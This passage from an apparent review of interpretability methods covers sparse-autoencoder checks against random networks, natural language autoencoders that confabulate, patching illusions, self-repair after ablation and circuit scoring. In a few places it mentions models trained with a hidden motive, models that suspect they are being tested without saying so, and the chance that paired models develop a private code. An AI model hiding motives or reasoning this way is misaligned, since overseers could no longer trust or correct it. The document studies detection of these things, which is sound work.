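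Researchers commonly calculate this score in three ways. In simulation scoring, the language model predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real strengths. This needs a lot of computation, so many researchers use simpler tests. In detection, the language model only identifies which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

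Cunningham and colleagues reported simulation scores for the first five features in one layer. The label "legal terms and court case references" sounds convincing but scored only 0.19, while a label about the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55. On average, features in early layers scored far higher than random directions in the same network or components from principal component analysis, but this advantage almost disappeared in the last layer.

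Even a perfect score would show only that the label predicts when the feature is active, not what the feature does or that the network learned it. Testing random directions in a trained network cannot show whether learning matters, because the activity along them still comes from trained weights.

### Features of random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) therefore tested sparse autoencoders the way Adebayo and colleagues had tested heat maps. They compared trained Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with random versions of the same models. One version had the weights from before training. Another had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones in each part of the network. A third kept the trained embeddings, the table that turns each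 token into its first list of numbers, and randomised the layers between input and output.

The negative control used the trained model but replaced every token's embedding with fresh random noise. The same word then had a different embedding each time it occurred, so no label should have predicted anything.

The researchers trained the autoencoders on 100 million tokens of text and picked 100 features at random from each. A Llama model with 70 billion weights wrote the labels and ran the fuzzing test. For the largest Pythia model, the results for the trained and random networks largely overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The autoencoders also rebuilt the activity of random networks about as well as the activity of trained ones.

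The labels for random networks can be correct. If a feature is active only on the word "river", then "the word river" correctly describes when it is active, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned about rivers. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that a random network still does something simple with its input, and that a sparse autoencoder may describe this faithfully.

The features of trained and random networks did differ in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this spread using entropy, which is zero for a feature that is active on only one token. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random networks it tended to be lower and didn't rise, so the features remained tied to one or a few words. But high entropy alone doesn't indicate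 abstraction, because the noise control also had consistently high entropy.

Two earlier studies found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues found that label scores separated trained from random one-layer language models. This fits Heap and colleagues' results, in which random versions of the smallest Pythia model scored relatively low and the gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew. Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because many meaningful things, such as the word "serendipitous", are rare in text, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be. The chess researchers could also check features against facts about the board, such as whether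 a knight is on f3, which is a harder test than predicting where a feature is active.

Heap and colleagues propose two possible reasons why random networks produce such features. The first is that text already has the structure that sparse autoencoders look for, and random weights preserve it. If the input is a sum of a few directions with strengths z, written x = Dz, then multiplying it by any table of weights W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has new directions but the same strengths. The second is that random layers make their input sparser. In a small experiment, the researchers passed two datasets through a random two-layer network, one with planted features and one of bell-curve noise. Before the data went through the network, a sparse autoencoder could describe the dataset with planted features using far fewer features than it needed for the noise. Afterwards, the difference was small. The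 researchers don't know which reason matters more in language models.

### Recovering planted features

Random networks cannot show whether the features found in a trained network are the right ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find the right features, using artificial activity built from known ones. The known features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each example was the sum of about 20 of them at various strengths. The researchers set the autoencoders to use the correct total number of features and the correct number per example, which nobody knows for a real model.

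The team compared each planted direction with the closest learned one by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the easier setting, where all the planted features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, but the other three designs recovered almost none. One of these, BatchTopK, which limits the number of features per batch of examples instead of per example, found only three of the 3,200 with a similarity above 0.8. Those three designs still explained about 67 per cent of the variance, which researchers would usually consider fairly good.

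In the more realistic setting, the most common features could be about 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, and the others recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

An autoencoder can reconstruct activity well without recovering the features behind it, partly because common features contribute most of the activity. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all appearances. An autoencoder that learns only these can therefore rebuild much of the activity, and the many rare features barely affect its score.

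The other reason is that wrong features can add up to the right total. In the French law example, the "French law" feature rebuilds the activity perfectly even if the network combined two separate features. A long list of features makes this much easier. The autoencoder has only 100 numbers to match, but it can choose 20 features from 3,200 in about 5 × 10⁵¹ ways and also adjust their strengths, so many wrong combinations will come close.

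The planted features appeared independently, whereas features of real text tend to occur together. Korznikov and colleagues therefore repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a collection of artificial data with related features. TopK again did best. When each autoencoder used 20 features at a time, the average similarity between a true feature and the closest learned one was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others, although every autoencoder explained at least 77 per cent of the variance.

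### Autoencoders with random parts

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues kept parts of the autoencoder random and trained the rest. If the usual scores depend on learning the right features, the random parts should lower them a lot. Most of the tests used Google's Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights, with 73,728 features in each autoencoder.

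They used three standard tests besides reconstruction. The first was the label score, here the share of passages for which a language model correctly predicted whether a feature was active. In the probing test, a program picks the feature whose activity differs most between texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and uses it to classify texts by that property. Guessing would score 0.5. In the editing test, a program replaces some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but give the same answers as before to other questions about Paris, such as what language people speak there.

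The best versions with random parts scored close to the fully trained autoencoder, with 0.87 against 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. However, these scores come from different versions, as the BatchTopK figures show.

| Version | What stays random | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
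| Soft-frozen decoder | Directions stay near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | Directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | When each feature is active, apart from a threshold | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single version matched the trained one on everything. The frozen decoder did well at probing but poorly at editing. Its probing score is less surprising than it sounds, because the probing test uses only when each feature is active, which its encoder is free to learn. The frozen encoder is a better check of labels and probing. About 30 per cent of its features had label scores above 0.7, and its probing score was well above chance. With tens of thousands of random features to choose from, some will match a given property by luck.

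The features in the soft-frozen decoder may have moved substantially towards real ones. Each direction must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, but it can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any other direction. Two random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. However, when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the possible similarity to about 0.3, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. Partial learning of the directions therefore probably explains only a small part of the scores.

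### The case for sparse autoencoders

Both teams leave open the possibility that sparse autoencoders find something real. Heap and colleagues say that the features of trained models may contain more than those of random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs". In Korznikov and colleagues' tests across two language models and three layers, fully trained autoencoders did significantly better than the versions with random parts in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. These comparisons used only three training runs per version, but they show that training usually helps.

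TopK's success with planted features is a weaker defence, because on real activity, versions of TopK with random parts also performed nearly as well as the trained version. Korznikov and colleagues therefore think its advantage with planted features came from the simplified data.

A defender could also say that features were never meant to match concepts one to one, and that a group of features may represent a concept together. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers label and manipulate features one at a time, so this defence would give up the main uses of the method. They also repeated the probing test with the best five features instead of one. The trained autoencoders beat the best version with random parts by about 3 to 7 percentage points, a real but modest advantage.

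Researchers still use sparse autoencoders, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls them "a valuable tool". They can help researchers find things to investigate even if many features are wrong, but a high label score isn't enough to show that a particular feature is part of the model's mechanism.

### Explanations in whole sentences

Some researchers have dropped the fixed list of features and translate internal activity directly into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activity at one token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only these paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activity. If h is the original activity, z the text and R(z)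 the rebuilt activity, training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns to rebuild the activity more accurately, and the verbaliser gets a higher reward for texts that help it do so. The verbaliser wrote nonsense without preparation, so the developers first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. A penalty then kept the verbaliser's writing close to the style of these summaries. The finished systems explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activity.

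The developers point out that the objective does not require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activity. The two copies could in principle develop a private code. The developers found little sign of one, since paraphrasing the text or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) adds another check by scoring the texts with a separate reconstructor as well as the one trained alongside the verbaliser.

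The verbaliser's texts can be useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the texts mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led the developers to suspect faulty training examples, and they later found some in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. In a separate test, AI agents had to uncover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, agents that used it succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts without access to the training data, while agents with other tools succeeded in less than 3 per cent.

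But many of the specific claims in the texts are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about a passage's general theme were right more often than claims about names or details. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four natural language autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. For each autoencoder, the passage contradicted or failed to support more than 75 per cent of the verbaliser's claims. Even so, a language model that saw only the verbaliser's text could pick the passage's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

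Lek and colleagues also trained three of these systems themselves and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant in the systems for their Claude models. Neither result suggests that better reconstruction makes the texts more accurate.

The objective can also fail to reward useful information. Suppose the activity is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A text that rules out north and south is informative, but the average of east and west is still zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess doesn't improve. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activity. This copy may help it tell east from west, so the objective now rewards a text that rules out the other two directions. Flow-NLA limited the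 growth of unsupported claims and kept much of the gain in usefulness, but it doesn't check the claims against the passage.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, October 2026) argues that reconstruction is the wrong test of an explanation. The reconstructor can rebuild the activity from a text that identifies the model's state, even if the text is wrong about what that state does. The paper's hypothetical example is a text that lists apologetic words that activate a state, such as "sorry", and then adds that the model uses this state to break bad news gently. Only the claim about bad news explains anything. But if the list is enough to identify the state, somebody could delete that claim, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the reconstruction score might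 hardly change.

This example is hypothetical, but *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) describes an experiment close to it. Zhang and Turner trained a natural language autoencoder for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, using false summaries written by Claude in the first stage. After full training, the system explained 68 per cent of the variance, compared with 70 per cent for one that had started from ordinary summaries. Yet Claude, acting as judge, rated 99.3 per cent of the first system's claims about the passages as wrong. The ordinary system was not much better. Its share of correct claims fell from 21 per cent to 7.6 per cent during training.

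Zhang and Turner suggest that a few true details may carry most of the information. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. The final paragraph of each summary describes that word, and a system trained only on those paragraphs explained 67 per cent of the variance. The false claims may also vary with the passage in ways the reconstructor can learn. If Claude makes different kinds of false claims about recipes than about sport, the reconstructor can use them to tell which kind of passage it was.

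In another experiment, Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. Training removed it completely within 100 steps. The sentence was always the same, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. Training seems to remove statements that carry no information about the activity, but a false statement can stay if it varies with the activity.

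Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, had already noticed the problem. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the texts in Chalnev's system identified the right activity among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Chalnev took this mostly to confirm that the cycle worked, "not that the descriptions are good".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the reconstruction depends on whether claims are true. Deleting a single true claim about a passage damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But the effect was noisy, and deleting false claims related to the passage did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld think this would be expected if the score rewards closeness to the right state, since true claims are usually closest. The experiment covered only claims about the text, not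 claims about what the model was thinking or why.

The developers count an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, but their announcement warns that explanations can be wrong. They also read explanations for recurring themes and try to confirm important findings by other means. In one case, the explanations suggested that Claude was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". The developers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made similar changes in the text, reconstructed the activity from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activity. The model then followed the edited plan about half the time.

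Šekrst and Geld accept that this links the state to the model's output. They argue that the evidence comes from changing the model and observing what it does, not from the reconstruction score. They worry mainly about cases where no such check is available. Anthropic uses the method to detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The developers compared tests with real conversations, made test questions more realistic, and directly strengthened or weakened the activity associated with being tested. The measured suspicion generally changed as they predicted. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only tracks artificial wording would change in the same ways, so the results don't show that the model believes it is being tested.

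They propose that each explanation should list the claims that identify a state separately from the claims about what it does, since reconstruction supports only the identifying claims. Researchers could then edit a claim about what the state does and rebuild the activity. If the activity doesn't change, the score doesn't support that claim. If it does change, they can apply the difference to the model and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

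## Can an explanation pass an intervention test and still be wrong?

Researchers usually find an intervention more convincing than an observation. A label can correctly predict when a feature is active even if the network never uses that feature, but if changing the feature changes the output, the network must at least be able to respond to it. Researchers often conclude more than this, and they can be wrong because an intervention can open a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, later layers can hide the loss of an important part, and the worse of two circuits can get the higher standard score.

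### Ablation and patching

In the language models discussed here, each token has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. A layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small network that works on one token at a time. The model turns the final list into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. If one token's logit is 3.5 higher than another's, its probability is about 33 times as high, because e³·⁵ ≈ 33.

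Ablation removes or blanks a part of the network, much like the transistor lesions in the chip study. Later layers still need a number in that part's place, so researchers use zeros, the part's average over many inputs, or its value on an unrelated input (called resampling).

Patching replaces the activity of one part of a model with a value chosen for a purpose. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher runs the model on this sentence and saves the activity of one part, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activity in that part. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the part seems to matter for recalling where a landmark is.

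McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) note in *The Hydra Effect* that other researchers have suggested ablation as a gold standard for evidence about networks. Networks suit such experiments unusually well because a researcher can repeat a run with only one number changed and record all the effects.

### How a patch can imitate a real pathway

Patching a whole layer shows only roughly where information is. Because networks may represent things as directions rather than in single units, researchers also patch along one direction and leave the rest of the activity alone. If v is a direction of length 1, and h_A and h_B are the activities on inputs A and B, the patched activity is

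h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

where v·h is the amount of activity along v. A popular method for finding v is distributed alignment search (DAS). It adjusts the direction by training until patching along it changes the output in the desired way.

Makelov and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a network of three units. It multiplies its input x by the weights 1, 0 and 1 to get the activities of the units, then multiplies these by 0, 2 and 1 and adds up the results. The output always equals the input:

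0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x

Unit 1 copies the input but has no connection to the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always 0. Unit 3 alone determines the output. Suppose a researcher patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1.

| What the researcher patches | Activity of units 1, 2 and 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
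| Units 1 and 2 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The direction halfway between units 1 and 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The results for single units are all correct, but the last row misleadingly suggests that units 1 and 2 together carry the input to the output. The direction is (0.71, 0.71, 0), and the activity along it is 0.71 for input 1 and 3.54 for input 5. The patch adds the difference, 2.83, along the direction, which raises each of the two units by 2. Unit 2 then contributes 2 × 2 = 4 to the output, although it contributes nothing on ordinary inputs. The patch changes the output because unit 1 differs between the two inputs and unit 2 can affect the output, but neither unit does both.

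### The same effect in a language model

Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The model had to complete sentences that name two people and then repeat one name, such as "Mary and John were cooking, and John passed the salt to", where the right answer is "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier proposed a circuit for this task. In their account, four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads but contributes little.

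Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in that MLP anyway. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, so a successful patch would move the model towards the wrong name. Normally, the right name's logit is about 3.5 higher than the wrong name's. Patching along the learned direction reduced this gap by 46.7 per cent on average, which looks like good evidence that the MLP carries the position of the names.

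Several checks count against this. Copying the MLP's entire hidden activity should transfer anything that the learned direction transfers, but it widened the gap by 8 per cent, making the model slightly more confident in the right name. The MLP also turns 3,072 hidden units into 768 output numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity have no effect on its output. When the researchers removed the part of their direction that lay in these disconnected dimensions and patched along the rest, the reduction in the gap fell from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent. The disconnected part also differed more between the two kinds of sentence than the rest did, as unit 1 does in the small network.

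A direction in the residual stream after layer 8 did much better on the same checks. It reduced the gap by 140.7 per cent, enough to make the wrong name more probable on average. The reduction was still 127.5 per cent after removing the part of the direction that the name-copying heads cannot use. For the whole residual stream, it was 123.6 per cent.

Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction, with an even stronger effect than the original one. Such a patch therefore doesn't need anything the MLP has learned to succeed. The researchers expect similar directions to exist in most MLPs that lie between two communicating parts of a network.

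This may explain why Hase and colleagues found that a well-known editing method could change a fact by altering a layer that did not seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues showed that in many layers of a larger model, GPT-2 XL, such an edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, and that the intervention stops working without its disconnected part. A successful edit can activate a dormant pathway in a layer, so it doesn't show that the layer already stored the fact.

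### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the check for disconnected parts can rule out a real pathway. In the three-unit network, they took the direction of unit 3 and removed everything that cannot affect the output, which left (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this direction from input 5 into input 1 gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

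This result depends on keeping the remaining direction at its reduced length. Patching normally uses directions of length 1, which gives an output of 5, so the real pathway passes. (Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but the arithmetic gives the opposite.) But the imitation made from units 1 and 2 then passes too, because the network has only one output and removing the disconnected part leaves the same direction in both cases. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the check cannot identify the real pathway in this network. The check is more informative for the MLP in GPT-2, which has 768 outputs.

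Their objection to the language model experiment is more practical. The patch along the MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They also point out that a patch can greatly reduce the gap between the right and wrong answers, in percentage terms, without changing anything important. If it lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.505 to 0.5025, the gap shrinks by about half, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several parts often share one signal, so three parts with an effect of this size could together change the answer.

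The two teams mostly agree about the model. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and could switch the answer in about 70 per cent of cases by intervening on the residual stream after layer 8, but in only 4 per cent by intervening on the MLP. Counting changed answers would not have misled a researcher here. It is less reliable in the experiments on facts, where learned directions did change the model's answers. Wu and colleagues object that Makelov and colleagues trained each of those directions on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. That is a poor way to use DAS, but it shows how easily an intervention can succeed without identifying a mechanism.

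The imitation pathway may also be real but normally cancelled. In the three-unit network, patching along the direction in which unit 1 rises and unit 2 falls gives an output of −3, a change of −4. Patching along the direction in which both rise gives a change of +4. Patching both directions is the same as patching units 1 and 2 completely, and the two changes cancel. Makelov and colleagues admit that they cannot rule this out in GPT-2, but they think it unlikely that so many MLPs contain strong signals that cancel almost exactly. Their result with random weights supports them, because an untrained layer is unlikely to contain two useful pathways for this task. Wu and colleagues would still consider a well-supported case of a cancelled pathway "evidence of latent causal structure". This is reasonable if the question is what the network can be made to do, but not if the question is how it normally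 produces its answer.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

Patching a learned direction often has a larger effect than patching the whole state that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain why in *Whose Effect Is It?*. If a state is split into parts at right angles, the effects of patching each part add up to roughly the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts combined move the output in the opposite direction.

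In their two-dimensional example, the input changes the state by (1, 0), and the output rises by 1 for each unit of change in either dimension. Patching the whole state therefore raises the output by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) moves the state by about (0.85, 0.35) and raises the output by 1.21. The rest of the change, (0.15, −0.35), would lower the output by 0.21. Patching along this direction raises the output more than patching the whole state because it also moves the state in the second dimension, which the input doesn't change.

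DAS usually trains its direction with an objective that keeps rewarding a higher probability for the desired answer, so it tends to find such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models. They patched the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as switching the input. In 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, the learned direction had a larger effect than switching the input. The typical effect was between 1.6 and 3 times as large, depending on the model. When they changed only the training objective, to aim for the effect of switching the input, the typical result was within 3 per cent of that target.

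Earlier in the network, copying only the direction found by ordinary DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, copying the direction changed the output even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another location. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4 per cent of the effect of switching the input.

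Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of the whole state next to that of any learned direction. If the direction has a larger effect, the excess is not evidence about the location. If the whole state has no effect, the direction's success is not evidence that the network uses that location. This check takes little compute and no training, and it would have exposed the problem with the MLP direction in GPT-2, which had an effect of 46.7 per cent against −8 for the whole state.

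However, the check compares only the sizes of effects. In the three-unit network, copying all the units gives an output of 5, as does the imitation pathway, so the check detects no problem. It also detects an excess (140.7 per cent against 123.6) for the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful. Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge both cases.

### The hydra effect

Ablation can also make an important part look unimportant. McGrath and colleagues studied how a language model with 7 billion weights recalled facts, such as which sport a person played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the answer's logit while everything else stays the same. The total effect is the change in the logit after ablating the layer and letting all later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was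 smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disturb the layers that depend on it.

The reason was that later layers compensated. In one example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues called this the hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when somebody cut one off. They describe it with a simple formula. Let x be a part whose value is normally u, and let the output be

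y = x + f

where f is 0 if x equals u, and u otherwise. If u is 3, the output is normally 3, and all of it comes from x. If a researcher sets x to 0, f becomes 3 and the output is still 3. The ablation suggests that x does nothing, although x normally does everything.

Real compensation is only partial, restoring about 70 per cent of the loss in the middle layers, where it was strongest. Some of this came from MLPs that normally lower the logit of the leading answer and lowered it less after the ablation. Nobody knows why the model compensates. Wang and colleagues, who had seen similar backups in GPT-2, suspected dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so might encourage spare ones, but this model was trained without it.

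McGrath and colleagues studied whole layers and one collection of facts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads in several other models on a million tokens of ordinary text. They measured compensation by subtracting the actual drop in the right token's logit after ablation from the head's direct effect on that logit. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed compensation on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

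Even heads in the last layer showed compensation, although no later head or MLP could take over. The cause was normalisation, in which the model divides the final residual stream by its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains is scaled up. Suppose the right token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head scales up the rest by 2 per cent. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. If the rest is scaled up by 6 per cent, as might happen when researchers replace the head's output with zeros, the new logit is 10.07 and the head appears harmful. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30 per cent of the compensation.

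"Self-repair" is therefore a partly misleading name, since a division is not a backup mechanism. Another ordinary process may also contribute. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added, even without any ablation. It also found that a layer adjusts the strength of this correction to the previous layer's output. Suppose a layer adds 10 to a logit and the next layer takes away 3. Ablating the first layer would also remove the correction, so the logit would fall by 7 instead of 10. An analyst would record the difference of 3 as "repaired", even though nothing took over the layer's job.

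If ablating a part has little effect, that is only weak evidence that the part is unimportant. McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important parts are more likely to withstand ablation, and they recommend checking how later layers change after an ablation. Researchers can also ablate a part together with its suspected backup to find out whether the two can replace each other.

### How researchers score a circuit

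A circuit is a set of parts and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. To test it, they keep the circuit and replace the signals on all other connections, using zeros, averages or resampling. They then compare the output with that of the intact model. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, mainly use a faithfulness score based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

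F = −average of Σ p ln(p/q)

Here p is the probability the intact model gives a token, q is the probability with only the circuit intact, and the sum runs over all tokens. A perfect match scores 0, and any mismatch gives a negative score. If the model gives "Mary" 0.9 and "John" 0.1, and the circuit gives 0.8 and 0.2, the score is about −0.04.

Parts inside the circuit also receive signals from outside it. For example, a unit in the circuit might add two signals, a and b, subtract 5, and output 0 if the result is negative. If b comes from outside the circuit and is always 5 in the intact model, the unit passes on a. Replacing b with its average changes nothing, but replacing it with 0 makes the unit output 0 whenever a is 5 or less. The circuit then gets a poor score even though it contains the right unit. A worse circuit that doesn't depend on b might score higher.

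Geng and colleagues tested how often the score ranks the worse of two circuits of the same size above the better one. They measured quality as the share of new prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the intact model when signals outside the circuit are resampled. For the Greater-Than task, where the model has to complete a range of years with a later year, they instead counted any later year as correct.

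They began with circuits that other researchers had published and replaced between one part and three quarters of the parts with others. On Greater-Than, the score ranked the worse of two altered circuits higher in 4.4 per cent of pairs when it used resampling, but in 53.4 per cent, slightly worse than chance, when it used zeros. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the higher-ranked circuit's accuracy was on average about 26 percentage points lower than the other's.

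Next, the researchers compared circuits from four automatic search methods on four tasks in ordinary language models. With resampling, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the search method. These errors were frequent but small, with an average loss of about 1 to 2 percentage points. The researchers measured quality on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement signals each, so where a prompt has one answer, a 1-point difference is three answers out of 300. Some of these rankings might reverse with different prompts.

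To test whether the replaced signals caused the errors, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs of circuits that differed in quality by at least half a point and were misranked on two separate sets of prompts. They restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside the circuits and recalculated the score. For 96 of the 100 pairs, they found a set of connections whose restoration corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of connections was enough.

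This is good evidence that the outside signals can determine which circuit ranks higher. But the 96 per cent figure can't be generalised to all errors that restoring signals might correct, because the pairs were not a random sample and the researchers tried up to 50 sets of connections for each. It would also be useful to know how often the same search can reverse a correct ranking.

### Is their measure of quality fair?

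Geng and colleagues check the score against a measure of quality that also replaces the signals outside a circuit, so both could penalise a good circuit for the same reason. If a score based on zeros disagrees with a measure based on resampling, that shows that the choice of replacement matters, but not which result is closer to the mechanism. Resampling is probably the better choice because its signals at least occur in real runs, but a signal from one sentence may make no sense in another.

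The score and the measure of quality can disagree even when both use resampling, because they measure different things. Suppose the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The first circuit nearly matches the intact model's probabilities but gives the wrong answer, while the second gives the right answer but with probabilities far from the model's. The score ranks the first circuit higher and the measure of quality ranks the second higher, and neither ranking is clearly a mistake.

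Geng and colleagues defend their measure by noting that known or well-studied circuits usually score well on it. The published circuit for the task with Mary and John agrees with the model on 99 per cent of answers, and agreement generally falls as more of a circuit's parts are replaced. But the published circuit for another task, completing code documentation, agrees on only 34 per cent, and several of the search methods found circuits that scored higher on average. Either the published circuit for that task describes the mechanism poorly, or the measure is not a reliable test of whether it does.

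Their most convincing cases come from InterpBench, a set of small models with built-in mechanisms. In one of these models, the true circuit agreed with the intact model on 99.9 per cent of answers. Yet when zeros were used as the replacement values, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 72 per cent of comparisons between the true circuit and an altered one. The higher-ranked circuit was on average 61 percentage points worse, so it must usually have been the altered one. The researchers knew which circuit was the mechanism, so they didn't have to rely on the measure of quality alone to judge the score. They don't know this in an ordinary language model, and they acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without being its mechanism.

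## What if several incompatible explanations fit equally well?

Several circuits may match the same network's answers equally well. This is an example of non-identifiability, in which the available evidence is not enough to choose between incompatible explanations. It can arise even when every measurement is correct and every candidate explanation has passed every test.

### Two wirings for one function

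The logical function XOR takes two inputs, A and B, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One circuit for it has an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NAND gate, which outputs 1 unless both inputs are 1. The circuit outputs 1 when both gates do. Another circuit has one gate for "A but not B" and one for "B but not A", and outputs 1 when either gate does.

The two wirings give the same output for all four possible inputs, so nobody can tell them apart from their inputs and outputs alone. Measuring the gates distinguishes them, because when both inputs are 1, the OR gate in one wiring outputs 1, but both gates in the other output 0.

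Looking inside a neural network is less conclusive because its units produce a range of numbers instead of only 0 and 1. For example, a network can compute the XOR of A and B using two units that replace negative results with 0. Unit 1 calculates 2 − A − B, unit 2 calculates 3 − 2A − 2B, and the output is three times unit 1 minus twice unit 2.

| Inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
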